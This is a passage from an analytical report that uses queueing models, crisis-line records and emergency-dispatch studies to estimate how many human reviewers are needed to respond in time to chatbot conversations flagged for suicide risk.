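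Abandonment has a large effect on waits even when few people leave. Gans and colleagues fitted the Erlang A model, which accounts for abandonment, to a busy half-hour at a health insurer's call centre with 223 agents. They estimated that callers would wait 30 minutes on average before giving up. Erlang C, which ignores abandonment, implied that the agents had more work than they could do. Even with two more agents, it predicted a wait of nearly seven minutes, roughly ten times too long. In the fitted Erlang A model, removing five agents would have nearly doubled both the waiting time and the share of callers who gave up.

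The 60-an-hour example is easy to calculate if users' average patience is also 12 minutes. Each person then leaves at the same rate whether waiting or talking to a counsellor, so the number of people present follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 12, however many counsellors there are. With thirteen counsellors, the average time in the queue is 57 seconds, compared with 8.5 minutes under Erlang C, but 7.9% of users, or about five an hour, leave without reaching anyone.

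Ten counsellors working without pause could answer only 50 of the 60 people who arrive each hour. Yet the average time in the queue is 2.6 minutes, slightly better than the 2.9 minutes that fourteen reviewers achieve when nobody leaves, so a manager looking at the average would see nothing wrong. But 21% of users, about thirteen an hour, give up waiting. If users were less patient, the queue would be even shorter and more of them would leave. Waiting times from a crisis line are therefore of little use without the abandonment rate.

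Gans and colleagues recommend Erlang A as the standard model, partly because managers complain that software based on Erlang C overestimates how many people they need to hire. Erlang A is also the better predictor for crisis services. A shop may accept that a few customers hang up, since they can call again tomorrow, but the people who leave a crisis queue may include those in most danger. A crisis service should therefore first set a target for the share of people who leave, and then one for the wait.

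In asynchronous review, a flag stays in the queue whether the user closes the chat, calms down or attempts suicide. If the company clears a backlog by deleting old flags unread, the queue gets shorter without anyone reviewing them, much as a phone queue gets shorter when callers hang up. A useful record would show how many flags expired, how old the oldest one was, and the average wait for those that someone opened.

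### Putting urgent cases first

So far the reviewers have taken flags in order of arrival, so a user who has already taken an overdose could wait behind thirty flags for ambiguous jokes. *Triage* means handling the most urgent cases first. It changes waiting times greatly and requires no additional staff.

Let the software mark one flag in ten as urgent, with thirteen reviewers on duty. A reviewer who finishes a case always takes an urgent flag next if there is one, but does not break off a case already under way. If *ρ*₁ is the utilisation due to urgent cases alone and *ρ* the total utilisation, the mean waits are

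urgent: *W*₀ / (1 − *ρ*₁)

other: *W*₀ / ((1 − *ρ*₁)(1 − *ρ*))

where *W*₀ = *C* × *S*/*N*. Alan Cobham published formulas of this kind in 1954, and they assume that both groups take equally long to handle. *W*₀ is about 39 seconds, the average time until some reviewer becomes free. Urgent flags wait 43 seconds and the others 9.3 minutes. Nine tenths of the users lose less than a minute each compared with the 8.5-minute average, and the remaining tenth gain nearly eight.

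Priority also protects urgent cases when the team can't keep up. At 66 flags an hour, the backlog of ordinary flags grows without limit, but an urgent one still waits only about a minute. To keep that wait short, the team needs enough capacity for the urgent cases and a reviewer finishing an ordinary case every minute or so. If reviewers could interrupt an ordinary case, urgent flags would hardly wait at all.

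The advantage shrinks with *over-triage*, when the software rates cases as more urgent than they are. If nine in ten flags are marked urgent, the urgent ones wait 3.8 minutes and the rest wait 50. The average wait across all flags stays at 8.5 minutes however many are marked urgent, because triage reorders the work without reducing it.

*Under-triage*, rating a case as less urgent than it is, does more harm to the individual user. A true emergency in the ordinary queue waits 9.3 minutes, longer than it would without triage, and during an overload it may wait indefinitely. The company could limit this delay by moving any flag up after a fixed time, or by rescoring the conversation whenever the user writes. Rescoring seems better because it responds to new signs of danger, not just to the flag's age.

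### The chance that help arrives in time

The share of users whom a reviewer reaches within the intervention window depends on both the wait and the deadline. Let *D* be the time from the message until it is too late, and *d* the time a reviewer needs after opening the flag. If *D* is longer than *d*, then

probability of acting in time = 1 − *C* × e^(−(*N* − *R*)(*D* − *d*)/*S*)

If *D* is shorter than *d*, the probability is zero.

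The table below assumes that flags arrive at 60 an hour and that reviewers take them in order, spending an average of 12 minutes on each. Reading, deciding and acting take eight of those minutes, as in the invented case, and notes and follow-up take the other four. The table ignores the ten seconds of automated detection and assumes that the action takes effect at once, as a message on the user's screen might.

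| Time available after the message | 13 reviewers | 14 reviewers | 16 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 minutes | 40% | 65% | 89% |
| 20 minutes | 74% | 93% | over 99% |
| 60 minutes | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Adding reviewers most helps users who have about ten to twenty minutes. It doesn't help users with five minutes, and almost everyone with an hour gets a timely review even with thirteen reviewers. If the action were notifying the sister, who took 16 minutes to respond, *d* would be 24 minutes and the first three rows would all be zero.

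Users' deadlines vary, and the Houston intervals between decision and attempt give a rough idea of how much. If, as before, each survivor had written to a chatbot at the moment of deciding, and the intervals were spread evenly within each reported range, thirteen reviewers would act in time for about 61% of survivors, fourteen for 67% and sixteen for 70%. An unlimited number would do so for 71%.

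Hiring more than sixteen reviewers would therefore achieve almost nothing, because the remaining 29% of cases leave less than the eight minutes a reviewer needs to act after opening the flag. If the sixteen could act within four minutes of opening it, perhaps because software had picked out the important messages, the share of cases in which they acted in time would rise from 70% to about 79%, even if each case still took 12 minutes in total. Thirteen reviewers with accurate triage would do as well as sixteen without it. The share of attempts prevented would be lower than these figures, because an action taken in time may still not work.

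### The load at a large chatbot

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. This is the best public figure for the number of people involved. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure, and that the estimate might change substantially as its methods improved.

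OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer share, but ChatGPT has gained users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item relaying a Bloomberg report, put the figure at over 1.2 billion by December. If the share has stayed the same, 1.8 million people a week now have such conversations.

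With one case per person and 10 minutes per case, that comes to about 10,700 cases an hour and an offered load of 1,786, which means that nearly 1,800 reviewers would be busy at any moment. The square-root rule with a *β* of 1 adds 42 more, and the average wait would then be about three seconds. If each reviewer worked on cases for 30 hours a week after breaks, training and leave, the company would have to employ about 10,000 people to keep 1,828 on duty for all 168 hours of the week, and more if cases peaked in the evening.

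| Assumption, at 10 minutes a case | Cases per week | Reviewers busy on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% of 900 million users | 1.35 million | 1,339 |
| 0.15% of 1.2 billion users | 1.8 million | 1,786 |
| The same, with four false flags for every true one | 9 million | 8,929 |
| Only the most urgent 2% of the 1.8 million | 36,000 | 36 |

The third row includes false positives because no detector flags only the right people. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, as doctors do when they test for a rare disease. The ratio of one true flag in five is invented, and the real ratio depends on how the company sets its threshold. The number of cases also grows if reviewers open one for each message. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If each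 of the 1.2 billion users sent 20 messages a week, reviewers would have 12 million messages to read each week. At 10 minutes per message, that would keep almost 12,000 people busy at any time, on average.

However, the 0.15% includes cases that are not emergencies. Some people describe a plan they do not mean to carry out that night, and some of them would be safe with a slower review or none.

A company that did hire on this scale would have to keep hiring as its user base grew. ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users in two months, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarises an interview with the head of the consumer product. A team sized by the square-root rule for 1 billion users would have 1,527 people on duty. At 1.2 billion users, that team would be about 260 people short. After one day, the backlog would exceed 37,000 cases, and each new case would wait about four hours.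 The actual team is far smaller. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

The workload in the last row of the table is much more manageable. If software could pick out the 36,000 most urgent cases a week, 43 reviewers on duty would be enough to open each one within about 15 seconds on average, and about 240 employees could cover those posts around the clock. The other 1.76 million people would get only the chatbot's reply, or a review hours later, and any emergency the software missed would wait just as long.

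## What crisis line records show about waiting

Crisis lines handle queues of people in distress, so their records show how such queues behave in practice. A detailed record exists for the 988 Lifeline, a US network of more than 200 independent centres that answer calls, texts and web chats. SAMHSA, a federal health agency, oversees the network. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, covers about 19.1 million contacts between July 2022, when the 988 number went live, and September 2025.

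### Half a minute for a call, up to 12 for a text

| | Calls | Texts | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts in July 2022 | 245,905 | 33,279 | 75,441 |
| Contacts in September 2025 | 460,264 | 119,747 | 92,936 |
| Monthly answer rate | 83% at the start, 90% at the end | 82% to 100% | 70% to 99% |
| Monthly average time to answer | 31 to 39 seconds | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes |
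| Average conversation, September 2025 | 14 minutes | 53 minutes | 30 minutes |

Callers waited about half a minute on average every month, while the monthly average for texters ranged from less than a minute to more than twelve. Many individual waits were longer than these averages. If the Houston survivors had contacted 988 when they decided to attempt suicide, about 3% would have made the attempt before a counsellor answered a call after 35 seconds, and about 35% before a counsellor answered a text after 12 minutes.

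Text waits still varied widely from month to month in the last year of the audit. GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* (2026) gives monthly averages of about one to nine minutes for texts and one to five for chats between October 2024 and September 2025. For calls, 988 Lifeline's *In-State KPI Report June 2026* (2026) lists about 481,000 that month to centres in 54 states and territories. The centres answered 86%, 9% of callers hung up, and 4% went on to a national backup centre. Average waits ranged from 1.6 seconds in one state to 47 seconds in another. Total demand has also kept growing. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that calls, texts and chats together have often approached or passed 700,000 a month since late 2025.

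SAMHSA's *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics* explains that timing begins only when the person has picked a service from a menu, so the official average wait leaves out the recorded message and the short survey that comes before a web chat. It also leaves out everyone who gives up before a counsellor answers. A 988 service for LGBTQ+ young people, which closed in July 2025, never had a monthly average wait above 55 seconds for chats. Yet in its worst month, its counsellors answered only about a third of chats, and the other users either left or moved to another queue.

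### Why text queues grow

Text conversations are long mainly because people pause between messages. In September 2025, texts made up 18% of contacts but took about as much conversation time as calls, which made up 68%. One texter therefore takes almost as much of a counsellor's time as four callers, unless the counsellor uses the pauses to talk to someone else.

SAMHSA officials told GAO that the worst delays followed a jump in texts and chats in June and July 2024. They attributed the jump mainly to outside advertising campaigns and technical improvements. Waits rose again from June to September 2025 as more people texted and conversations grew longer. Staffing is also thinner for texts than for calls. Some states don't offer local text and chat services around the clock, so the national backup centres cover the gaps. KFF cites a 2025 survey in which about three in four centres reported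 staff shortages.

Making a service easier to reach can make it slower. When the LGBTQ+ service got a shorter pre-chat survey, more people stayed long enough to join the queue. Waits went up, and officials think the longer waits led more people to leave. A chatbot company that made its handover button more prominent could expect the same unless it also hired counsellors.

Some counsellors handle more than one text or chat at a time. SAMHSA officials say this can shorten the wait, which is plausible if the second person would otherwise stay in the queue until the first conversation ended. GAO's *Veterans Crisis Line* (2025) covers a separate federal service. It reports that the first reply to a text took less than 30 seconds on average when the responder had no other conversation, and about a minute when the responder had at least one. Users abandoned 5% of the chats that overlapped with another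 conversation, compared with 2% of the rest. But responders take overlapping conversations when the line is busy, so some of the difference would probably have appeared even without the overlap. Among the chat responders who answered GAO's survey, 43% said their workload could make it hard to be fully attuned to people's needs and ensure their safety.

Crisis lines can answer texts quickly. In the year to September 2025, the Veterans Crisis Line answered 98% of about 101,500 texts, after an average wait of 27 seconds. It had more than 1,100 responders for about 1.3 million contacts of all kinds, and its managers could move staff between the phones and the text service.

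### A deadline with a fallback

If nobody at a local centre answers a call within about two minutes, 988 reroutes it to a national backup centre. For texts and chats the limit is five minutes. Officials told GAO they chose these limits to keep waits short while giving people a fair chance of reaching a local counsellor, who would know the nearby clinics and mobile crisis teams better than a backup counsellor would.

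The backup system works well for calls. Even calls that reached the backup centres were answered in one and a half to two and a half minutes on average, including the local wait. For texts, the average wait at the backup centres reached 21 minutes 24 seconds in the worst month. The five-minute limit applies only to the local queue. When it expires, the texter joins a second queue, which receives overflow from every state at once during a national surge. Backup centres were the main service for texts, answering about 58% of them over the period.

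Rerouting can also fail for technical reasons. The Veterans Crisis Line's chat software offers a chat to another responder if the first does not accept it within 25 seconds. It picks whoever appears to have been free the longest, but doesn't detect when that person is on a break or has lost their internet connection. The software can therefore send the same chat back and forth between two absent responders until one of them returns. Between August and November 2024, 1,765 chats went to a second responder after the first did not accept in time, and 191 of those were redirected at least twice.

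The 988 service in Spanish has no time limit, because the backup centres work only in English. In the worst month, the average wait for texts reached 10 minutes 25 seconds. The answer rate for chats fell from about 99% in July 2023 to 76% in September 2025. The centre with the most Spanish text and chat staff had withdrawn in July 2025, and another had cut its hours to nights only. The service handled so few contacts, about 48 Spanish chats a day in September, that losing one centre mattered a great deal. Still, its average text wait in the worst month was only half as long as the English backup service's, which shows that a backup does little good if it has no spare staff.

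A company could apply a similar rule to flags that no reviewer has opened. The second team would need people who read the user's language and would have to be less busy than the first when the flags arrive.

### Who leaves the queue

On the Veterans Crisis Line, people whose texts were answered had waited an average of 30.5 seconds, while those who gave up had waited 2.6 minutes. For chats, the averages were 27.3 seconds and 1.6 minutes. The 2.6-minute average doesn't show how long a typical texter is willing to wait, because most got an answer before they would have given up.

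In *Using Discrete-Event Simulation to Model Web-Based Crisis Counseling Service Operation*, Chiang, Law and Yip (2024) handled this problem with survival analysis, which treats each answered user as someone who would have waited at least as long as they did. They studied Open Up, a free text counselling service for young people in Hong Kong. Mean patience was about 4.1, apparently in minutes, since their model runs in minutes. First-time users had less patience (3.5) than returning ones (5.3). By comparison, the health insurer's callers in the earlier example would have waited 30 minutes.

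The time users at Open Up were willing to wait followed an exponential distribution with a mean of about 4.1 minutes, so about 61% of unanswered users would still be waiting after two minutes, 29% after five and 9% after ten. Of 103,585 people who accepted the terms of service between October 2018 and November 2020, 42% dropped out before a counsellor took their case. In a simulation of November 2020, about 41% of those who accepted the terms got an answer almost at once, and 85% of the others left.

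Chiang and colleagues simulated each shift at Open Up because they judged that arrivals changed too much by the hour for the Erlang C or Erlang A queueing models to give reasonable staffing estimates. At the evening peak, three to five counsellors faced 13 to 16 new requests an hour, and even a low-risk chat took about 50 minutes. Raising the daily number of counsellors from 15 to 24 increased the share of visitors who reached one from 37% to 55%. The share levelled off at 64%, partly because a quarter of visitors never accepted the terms.

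Some callers hang up for reasons other than the wait. *Utilization and Operational Performance of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*, a study of Nevada's calls in 2025, found that the share of calls answered by local centres rose from 73% in February to 89% in August, but the share of callers who hung up fell only from 12.1% to 10.5%. Backup centres answered many of the calls Nevada missed, which may partly explain why hang-ups fell so little, but some callers probably change their minds within seconds.

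Questions asked before the queue can drive away more people than the queue does. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* reports that only 47% of the 5,825 users asked for a first name or alias gave one. Just 4% of users left when asked five questions about suicidal thoughts. People seem more willing to discuss suicide with a stranger than to give a name, even a false one. This is a problem for any chatbot company that wants contact details before it offers a counsellor.

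Texters who give up waiting are harder to count than chat users who do. In the Spanish service, the text answer rate stayed between 97% and 100%, even though the average wait passed ten minutes in one month. The chat answer rate fell to 76%, although the average wait never exceeded 2 minutes 39 seconds. A likely reason is that texters can put the phone down without losing their place, whereas closing a web page ends the chat. If so, some texts counted as answered reached people who had stopped looking at their phones.

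At Open Up, requests from people who had left stayed in the queue and looked just like those from people still waiting. A counsellor had to open each one and fill in a form to close it. Chiang and colleagues estimated that removing these requests automatically would raise the share of visitors reached by about four percentage points.

### Whether longer waits do harm

There is little evidence on this, and the closest study is also from Open Up. In *Assessing Heterogeneity in Sentiment Changes in Text-Based Counseling*, Fu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to label each user message in 6,207 first conversations as positive, neutral or negative. In 18% of the conversations the user's mood got worse and stayed worse. These users were more likely to have had recent thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and much more likely to leave abruptly.

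Fu and colleagues do not report queue time, which averaged 13 minutes, among the factors linked to worsening. This is only weak evidence that waiting is harmless, because the sample is limited to people who stayed until a counsellor arrived and then exchanged at least four messages. It leaves out anyone who gave up waiting. The tone of a conversation is also a poor guide to what someone does afterwards.

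Research on whether crisis lines help at all is more encouraging, but it doesn't distinguish calls answered quickly from calls answered slowly. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review, found nine studies of telephone lines in several countries, all of which reported less suicidal distress after the call. The studies measured distress in different ways, and an older review, *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, found hardly any randomised trials. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) cites a study that found 11% fewer suicide deaths than projected among Americans aged 15 to 34 between July 2022 and December 2024. The reductions were larger in the ten states where calls to 988 had grown most. This is consistent with the service saving lives, though other things also changed in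 those years.

Pew also reports that 988 centres lack data on what happens to people after a contact, so nobody can compare outcomes for people who texted during the June 2024 surge with outcomes for those who texted a few weeks earlier. That comparison would be one of the better ways to measure the harm from waiting. Without it, the case for answering quickly depends mostly on the short crises described earlier and on the number of people who leave before getting a reply.

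### What carries over to chatbots

Unlike people who contact a crisis line, a chatbot user whose message sets off an alert has not chosen to speak to a person and may not know that the alert exists. This user can't get tired of waiting for the reviewer, so the abandonment figures don't apply to asynchronous review. The user also has no reason to exaggerate. Open Up once let people rate their own risk through an automated questionnaire, which put 30% of cases in the two highest categories, while counsellors put 1% of the cases they screened in those categories. The service suspended the questionnaire after spot checks showed that some users were overstating their condition to jump the queue.

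The waiting times also measure different things. Help begins when a 988 counsellor answers, but the reviewer in the invented case still needed eight minutes after opening the flag. A 12-minute wait for a 988 text therefore means a shorter delay before help than a 12-minute wait for review. However, the texter hears from no one while waiting, whereas the chatbot user keeps getting replies, which may help or do harm.

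Live handover is much closer to a crisis line, because the user has to agree to talk to someone and then wait. Some will refuse, and those who accept may be less patient than Open Up's users, since they did not set out to find a counsellor and the chatbot still answers in seconds. Alternatively, talking to the chatbot may make the wait easier. If they behaved like Open Up's users, a company would have to connect them within about two minutes to keep even 60% of them.

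988 receives about 700,000 contacts a month, or 160,000 a week. The earlier estimate of 1.8 million ChatGPT users a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent is about eleven times that. ChatGPT's users live all over the world, and many people contact 988 about other kinds of distress, so the ratio compares workloads rather than needs. If counsellors had answered every contact in September 2025, 988 would have had about 360 conversations under way at once, on average.

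Handing over only the most urgent 2% of those ChatGPT users would mean 36,000 conversations a week, or 22% of 988's current volume. If each lasted 30 minutes, the average length of a 988 chat, they would occupy about 107 counsellors at any given time, three times as many as 10-minute reviews of the same cases would.

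## What emergency dispatch shows about acting before the facts are known

Unlike a crisis line counsellor, who can spend half an hour finding out what is wrong, an emergency dispatcher often sends an ambulance within a minute or two, based on a frightened caller's account. The dispatcher corrects the decision later if it was wrong. Ambulance services also record their delays, which researchers have compared with patient survival.

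### One call from start to finish

Suppose a man in England dials 999 because his mother has collapsed. A call handler will probably answer within seconds, since the average in July 2026 was six seconds, according to NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026). The handler first asks a few fixed questions, such as whether she is awake and breathing, which are meant to identify the most urgent cases before anyone knows the cause. NHS England's *Ambulance Quality Indicators* (2026), which sets the rules for measuring ambulance performance, requires every ambulance service to use these questions.

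The man replies that she won't wake up and is making odd gasping noises. These signs are enough for the handler to suspect cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. The handler gives the call the highest category and sends an ambulance, though she may have fainted or had a seizure.

While the ambulance travels, the handler tells the man how to give his mother cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) by pressing hard and fast on her chest to keep her blood moving. *Recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency calls* (Viereck, Møller and colleagues, 2017) lists these instructions among the dispatcher's main tasks, along with recognising the arrest, sending the crew and directing someone to the nearest defibrillator, a device that can restore a normal heartbeat with an electric shock.

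The handler can change the category as new facts come in, until the crew arrives. If the mother sits up and starts talking, the handler can go through the triage questions again and lower her category, or raise it for a patient who gets worse. The response clock can restart at an upgrade, so a patient who waited 40 minutes in too low a category and another eight after the upgrade may appear in the statistics as an eight-minute response. A chatbot company that timed its reviews from the latest alert would hide delays in the same way.

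### Deadlines that depend on the danger

American emergency centres have a common standard for the first step, answering the call. *New Call-Processing Standard Now Available*, from NENA, the professional association for 911 services, sets it at 90% of 911 calls answered within 15 seconds and 95% within 20. Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards* explains that the time is measured from the call's arrival until the caller and call-taker can speak, so any time spent in a recorded menu would count. King County's *911 Call Statistics* show that the centres around Seattle answered about 95% to 98% of calls in time in the year to September 2026.

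Los Angeles is much further from the standard. Its police department received 2.95 million 911 calls in 2024 and answered 2.40 million, or 81% (LAPD, 2026). Some of the callers who got no answer presumably hung up within seconds. The department used a calculator based on Erlang's formulas to estimate that it needed 100 operators over each 24 hours to meet the standard, far more than it had.

After answering a call, the handler still has to pass it to a crew. NFPA Journal (2023), a fire safety magazine, describes a study in which this took an average of 1 minute 18 seconds at centres that followed a published standard and nearly seven minutes at the others. Centres that follow standards may also have more staff, so the standard may not explain the whole difference. According to the same article, few centres meet the required times, and no scientific evidence shows that those particular times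 are vital.

England sets separate deadlines for the arrival of help. The 90th centile in the table is the time within which nine in ten incidents got a response.

| Category | Typical case | Standard | Mean, July 2026 | 90th centile, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cardiac arrest | Mean of 7 minutes, 90% within 15 | 8 min 0 s | 14 min 23 s |
| 2 | Suspected heart attack or stroke | Mean of 18 minutes, 90% within 40 | 29 min 49 s | 1 h 0 min 39 s |
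| 3 | Urgent but not immediately dangerous | 90% within 2 hours | 1 h 51 min 27 s | 4 h 19 min 33 s |
| 4 | Less urgent | 90% within 3 hours | 2 h 24 min 42 s | 5 h 36 min 41 s |

England has missed its seven-minute average response target for Category 1, the most urgent calls, every month since April 2021, but not by much. These patients are well protected when the service is under strain, as happens in priority queues when the top category is small. Parallel Parliament's *Ambulance Services* shows that the average Category 1 response in January 2026 was only eight seconds longer than in July, while the Category 2 average was more than five minutes longer.

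Category 2 made up about half of all incidents in February 2026 (372,001 of 737,526), and Category 1 about a tenth, according to NHS Providers, which represents England's health service trusts. NHS England had temporarily relaxed the Category 2 target to an average of 30 minutes.

### When minutes matter

Cardiac arrest has the clearest case for speed. Larsen, Eisenberg and colleagues (1993), in *Predicting survival from out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, fitted a model to 1,667 patients in King County whose hearts had gone into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that a shock can correct. They estimated

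survival (%) = 67 − 2.3*a* − 1.1*b* − 2.1*c*

where *a*, *b* and *c* are the minutes from collapse to CPR, to the first shock and to advanced care such as drugs. Say the crew arrives with a defibrillator after nine minutes and advanced care begins after thirteen. If nobody starts CPR before the crew does, the formula gives a 9% chance of survival. If the son starts after three minutes, it gives 23%, although the ambulance is no faster.

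The formula comes from old records and applies to one type of arrest, so those percentages are only a guide. A much larger Swedish study of 30,381 witnessed arrests, *Early Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Hasselqvist-Ax, Riva and colleagues, 2015), supports the same conclusion. Thirty days later, 10.5% of patients who had received CPR before the ambulance came were alive, compared with 4.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for the other differences they could measure between the groups, early CPR was still associated with about twice the odds of survival.

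Instructions over the phone seem to provide much of this benefit. *Dispatcher-Assisted Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation and Survival in Cardiac Arrest* (Rea, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2001) compared outcomes for 7,265 arrests in King County. Compared with no bystander CPR, the odds of survival were 45% higher when a bystander gave CPR with a dispatcher's help and 69% higher when a bystander gave it unaided. The evidence that instructions work is observational, because it would be unethical to assign callers to receive none.

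In *CPR with Chest Compression Alone or with Rescue Breathing*, Rea, Fahrenbruch and colleagues (2010) had dispatchers give callers one of two sets of instructions, chosen at random, in 1,941 cases. With instructions for compressions alone, 12.5% of patients survived to leave hospital, compared with 11.0% when the instructions also included rescue breaths. Survival was at least as high with the shorter instructions, though the difference could be due to chance.

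For most other emergencies, any effect of a few minutes' ambulance delay on the death rate is hard to detect. Blanchard, Doig and colleagues (2012), in *Emergency Medical Services Response Time and Mortality in an Urban Setting*, studied 7,760 potentially life-threatening calls in Calgary. Of the patients who waited eight minutes or more, 7.1% died, compared with 6.4% of those who waited less, a difference that could be due to chance. Newgard, Schmicker and colleagues (2010), in *Emergency Medical Services Intervals and Survival in Trauma*, found no link between response time and death among 3,656 seriously injured patients in North America.

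*Paramedic Response Time* (Pons, Haukoos and colleagues, 2005) examined 9,559 cases from one American city and also found no benefit from arriving within eight minutes. But patients at intermediate or high risk of dying did better when paramedics arrived within four minutes. An eight-minute standard may therefore be too slow for those patients and faster than necessary for everyone else.

These studies make fast responses look less effective than they are, because dispatchers hurry most for the patients who seem closest to death. And a study that compares seven minutes with nine can't show that an hour is harmless. Stroke treatment, for example, works less well the longer it is delayed, but the ambulance's journey to the patient is only part of the delay. In March 2026, English stroke patients reached hospital an average of 88 minutes after the 999 call, and those who received clot-dissolving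 drugs got them an average of 60 minutes after arriving. Saving five minutes at any stage, including the ambulance's response, would help.

### How often the first category is wrong

A service that acts on a few answers will miss some emergencies and respond to some false alarms. The best measurements come from *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), which matched emergency calls in Copenhagen with a national register of cardiac arrests. Of 169,049 calls, 1,110 concerned an arrest that no ambulance crew had witnessed. The *base rate*, the share of all screened cases that are true emergencies, was therefore 0.7%.

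The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, recognised 77.5% of the arrests. This is their *sensitivity*, the share of true emergencies that a person or program flags. Their *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged cases that are true emergencies, was 55.8%. They recognised about 860 arrests, missed about 250 and suspected about 680 that weren't there. So even trained people talking live with the caller under-triaged more than a fifth of cardiac arrests, and over-triaged about four patients for every five arrests they recognised. Some of the missed patients will still have got an ambulance quickly for another reason.

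Accuracy in identifying one dramatic condition is weak evidence of accuracy in general. English figures suggest considerable over-triage in the crowded Category 2. The Independent reported that about 40% of Category 2 calls were to get a call back from a doctor, nurse or paramedic, and that nearly half of the patients called back in trials were advised to use something other than an ambulance. These figures imply that almost a fifth of Category 2 patients did not need an ambulance, assuming that the clinicians were right.

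### A slower second look

Those callbacks are emergency medicine's closest equivalent to a reviewer reading a flagged conversation. A national advisory group decides in advance which symptoms are suitable for a callback, according to training slides from SECAmb (2025), the ambulance service for England's south-east coast. The remaining Category 2 calls go straight to dispatch, and Category 1 calls never wait for a clinician to call back.

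For a suitable call, the service may hold back the ambulance for up to five minutes while a senior clinician checks whether a callback makes sense. If it does, the call joins a queue for a clinician, and the service may hold the ambulance for another ten minutes. If that time runs out, the call automatically returns to its original position in the dispatch queue. While the ambulance is on hold, a new call from the patient or a bystander can still raise the case to a higher category.

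Patients on hold keep their original position, so the hold delays them less than its length suggests. A fifteen-minute hold delays nobody if no ambulance would have been free for half an hour, but if one becomes free after three minutes, it goes to someone else, and the patient on hold may wait much longer for the next. The check therefore adds the least delay when the service is busy. But under extreme pressure the limits rise to 10 and 30 minutes, and the hold alone could then last 40 minutes, more than twice the average that the standard allows for the whole response.

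HSJ, a trade journal for health service managers, reports in *National rollout for triage scheme which cut ambulance journeys* that the West Midlands service delayed some ambulances by up to 23 minutes for the clinician's call. London, the South West and the East Midlands avoided this delay by sending an ambulance as soon as one was free and letting the clinician call in the meantime. With this approach, a slow clinician at worst wastes an ambulance journey, and no patient waits because of the review.

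NHS England told HSJ that the pilot cut ambulance journeys by 4%, with no adverse incidents. That is a small reduction if almost a fifth of Category 2 patients didn't need an ambulance. A shortage of clinicians may explain part of the gap, since officials thought that having more would cut more journeys. Where ambulances left without waiting for a clinician to call the patient, some will also have arrived before the call.

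The safety claim of "no adverse incidents" is harder to assess because the number of calls is not given. Even if 3,000 patients had gone through the scheme without harm, the true rate of harm could plausibly be as high as one in a thousand. A death caused by a delayed ambulance is also counted as an incident only if someone notices the connection. In June 2025, Karin Smyth, a health minister, said in answer to a parliamentary question that the government had not assessed the merits of rolling out the London and West Midlands pilots nationally (*Ambulance Services*, 2025). By then ambulance services had been expected for about two years to adopt the approach, and NHS England (2025) planned to expand remote assessment further in 2026/27. The scheme is probably safe for most of the calls it covers because it excludes the most dangerous symptoms, but the safety of the longer holds is much less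 certain.

### The Copenhagen trial

Software that analyses the call as it happens might help compensate for slow and imperfect human judgement. Blomberg and colleagues tested this between September 2018 and December 2019 with a program that converted speech to text and estimated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. Across all the calls it processed, the program recognised 85.0% of arrests, compared with the dispatchers' 77.5%. It also raised far more false alarms than the dispatchers did, and only 17.8% of its alerts were for actual arrests.

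The trial randomised 5,242 calls in which the program suspected a cardiac arrest. In half of them, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen, and dispatchers who accepted it were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once. In the other half, the program recorded the alert without showing it. The researchers then excluded 4,588 calls, mostly because no arrest had occurred, and compared the remaining 654.

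| Outcome in confirmed arrests | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Program suspected an arrest, mean time | 1.39 minutes | 1.33 minutes |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Mean time to recognition | about 1.7 minutes | about 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Mean time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

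None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. The program was about 20 seconds ahead of the dispatchers in both groups, so showing them the alert saved no time. The dispatchers seem to have kept listening until what they heard convinced them.

They had some reason to, since about four in five alerts were false. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the program also gave no explanation for its predictions. The number of alerts was probably not the problem, because the centre received only about five a day. Blomberg and colleagues wrote that they should have given the dispatchers more training. They also noted that dispatchers who had learned from earlier alerts might have done better in the control group, which would hide some of the alerts' benefit.

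The trial also had less room to find an effect than its designers expected. They planned to detect a difference of ten percentage points with 356 calls in each group. But dispatchers without an alert already recognised 90.5% of the arrests the program caught, so acting on every alert could have raised recognition by only 9.5 points. With 654 calls in total, the observed difference of 2.6 points is compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about seven points.

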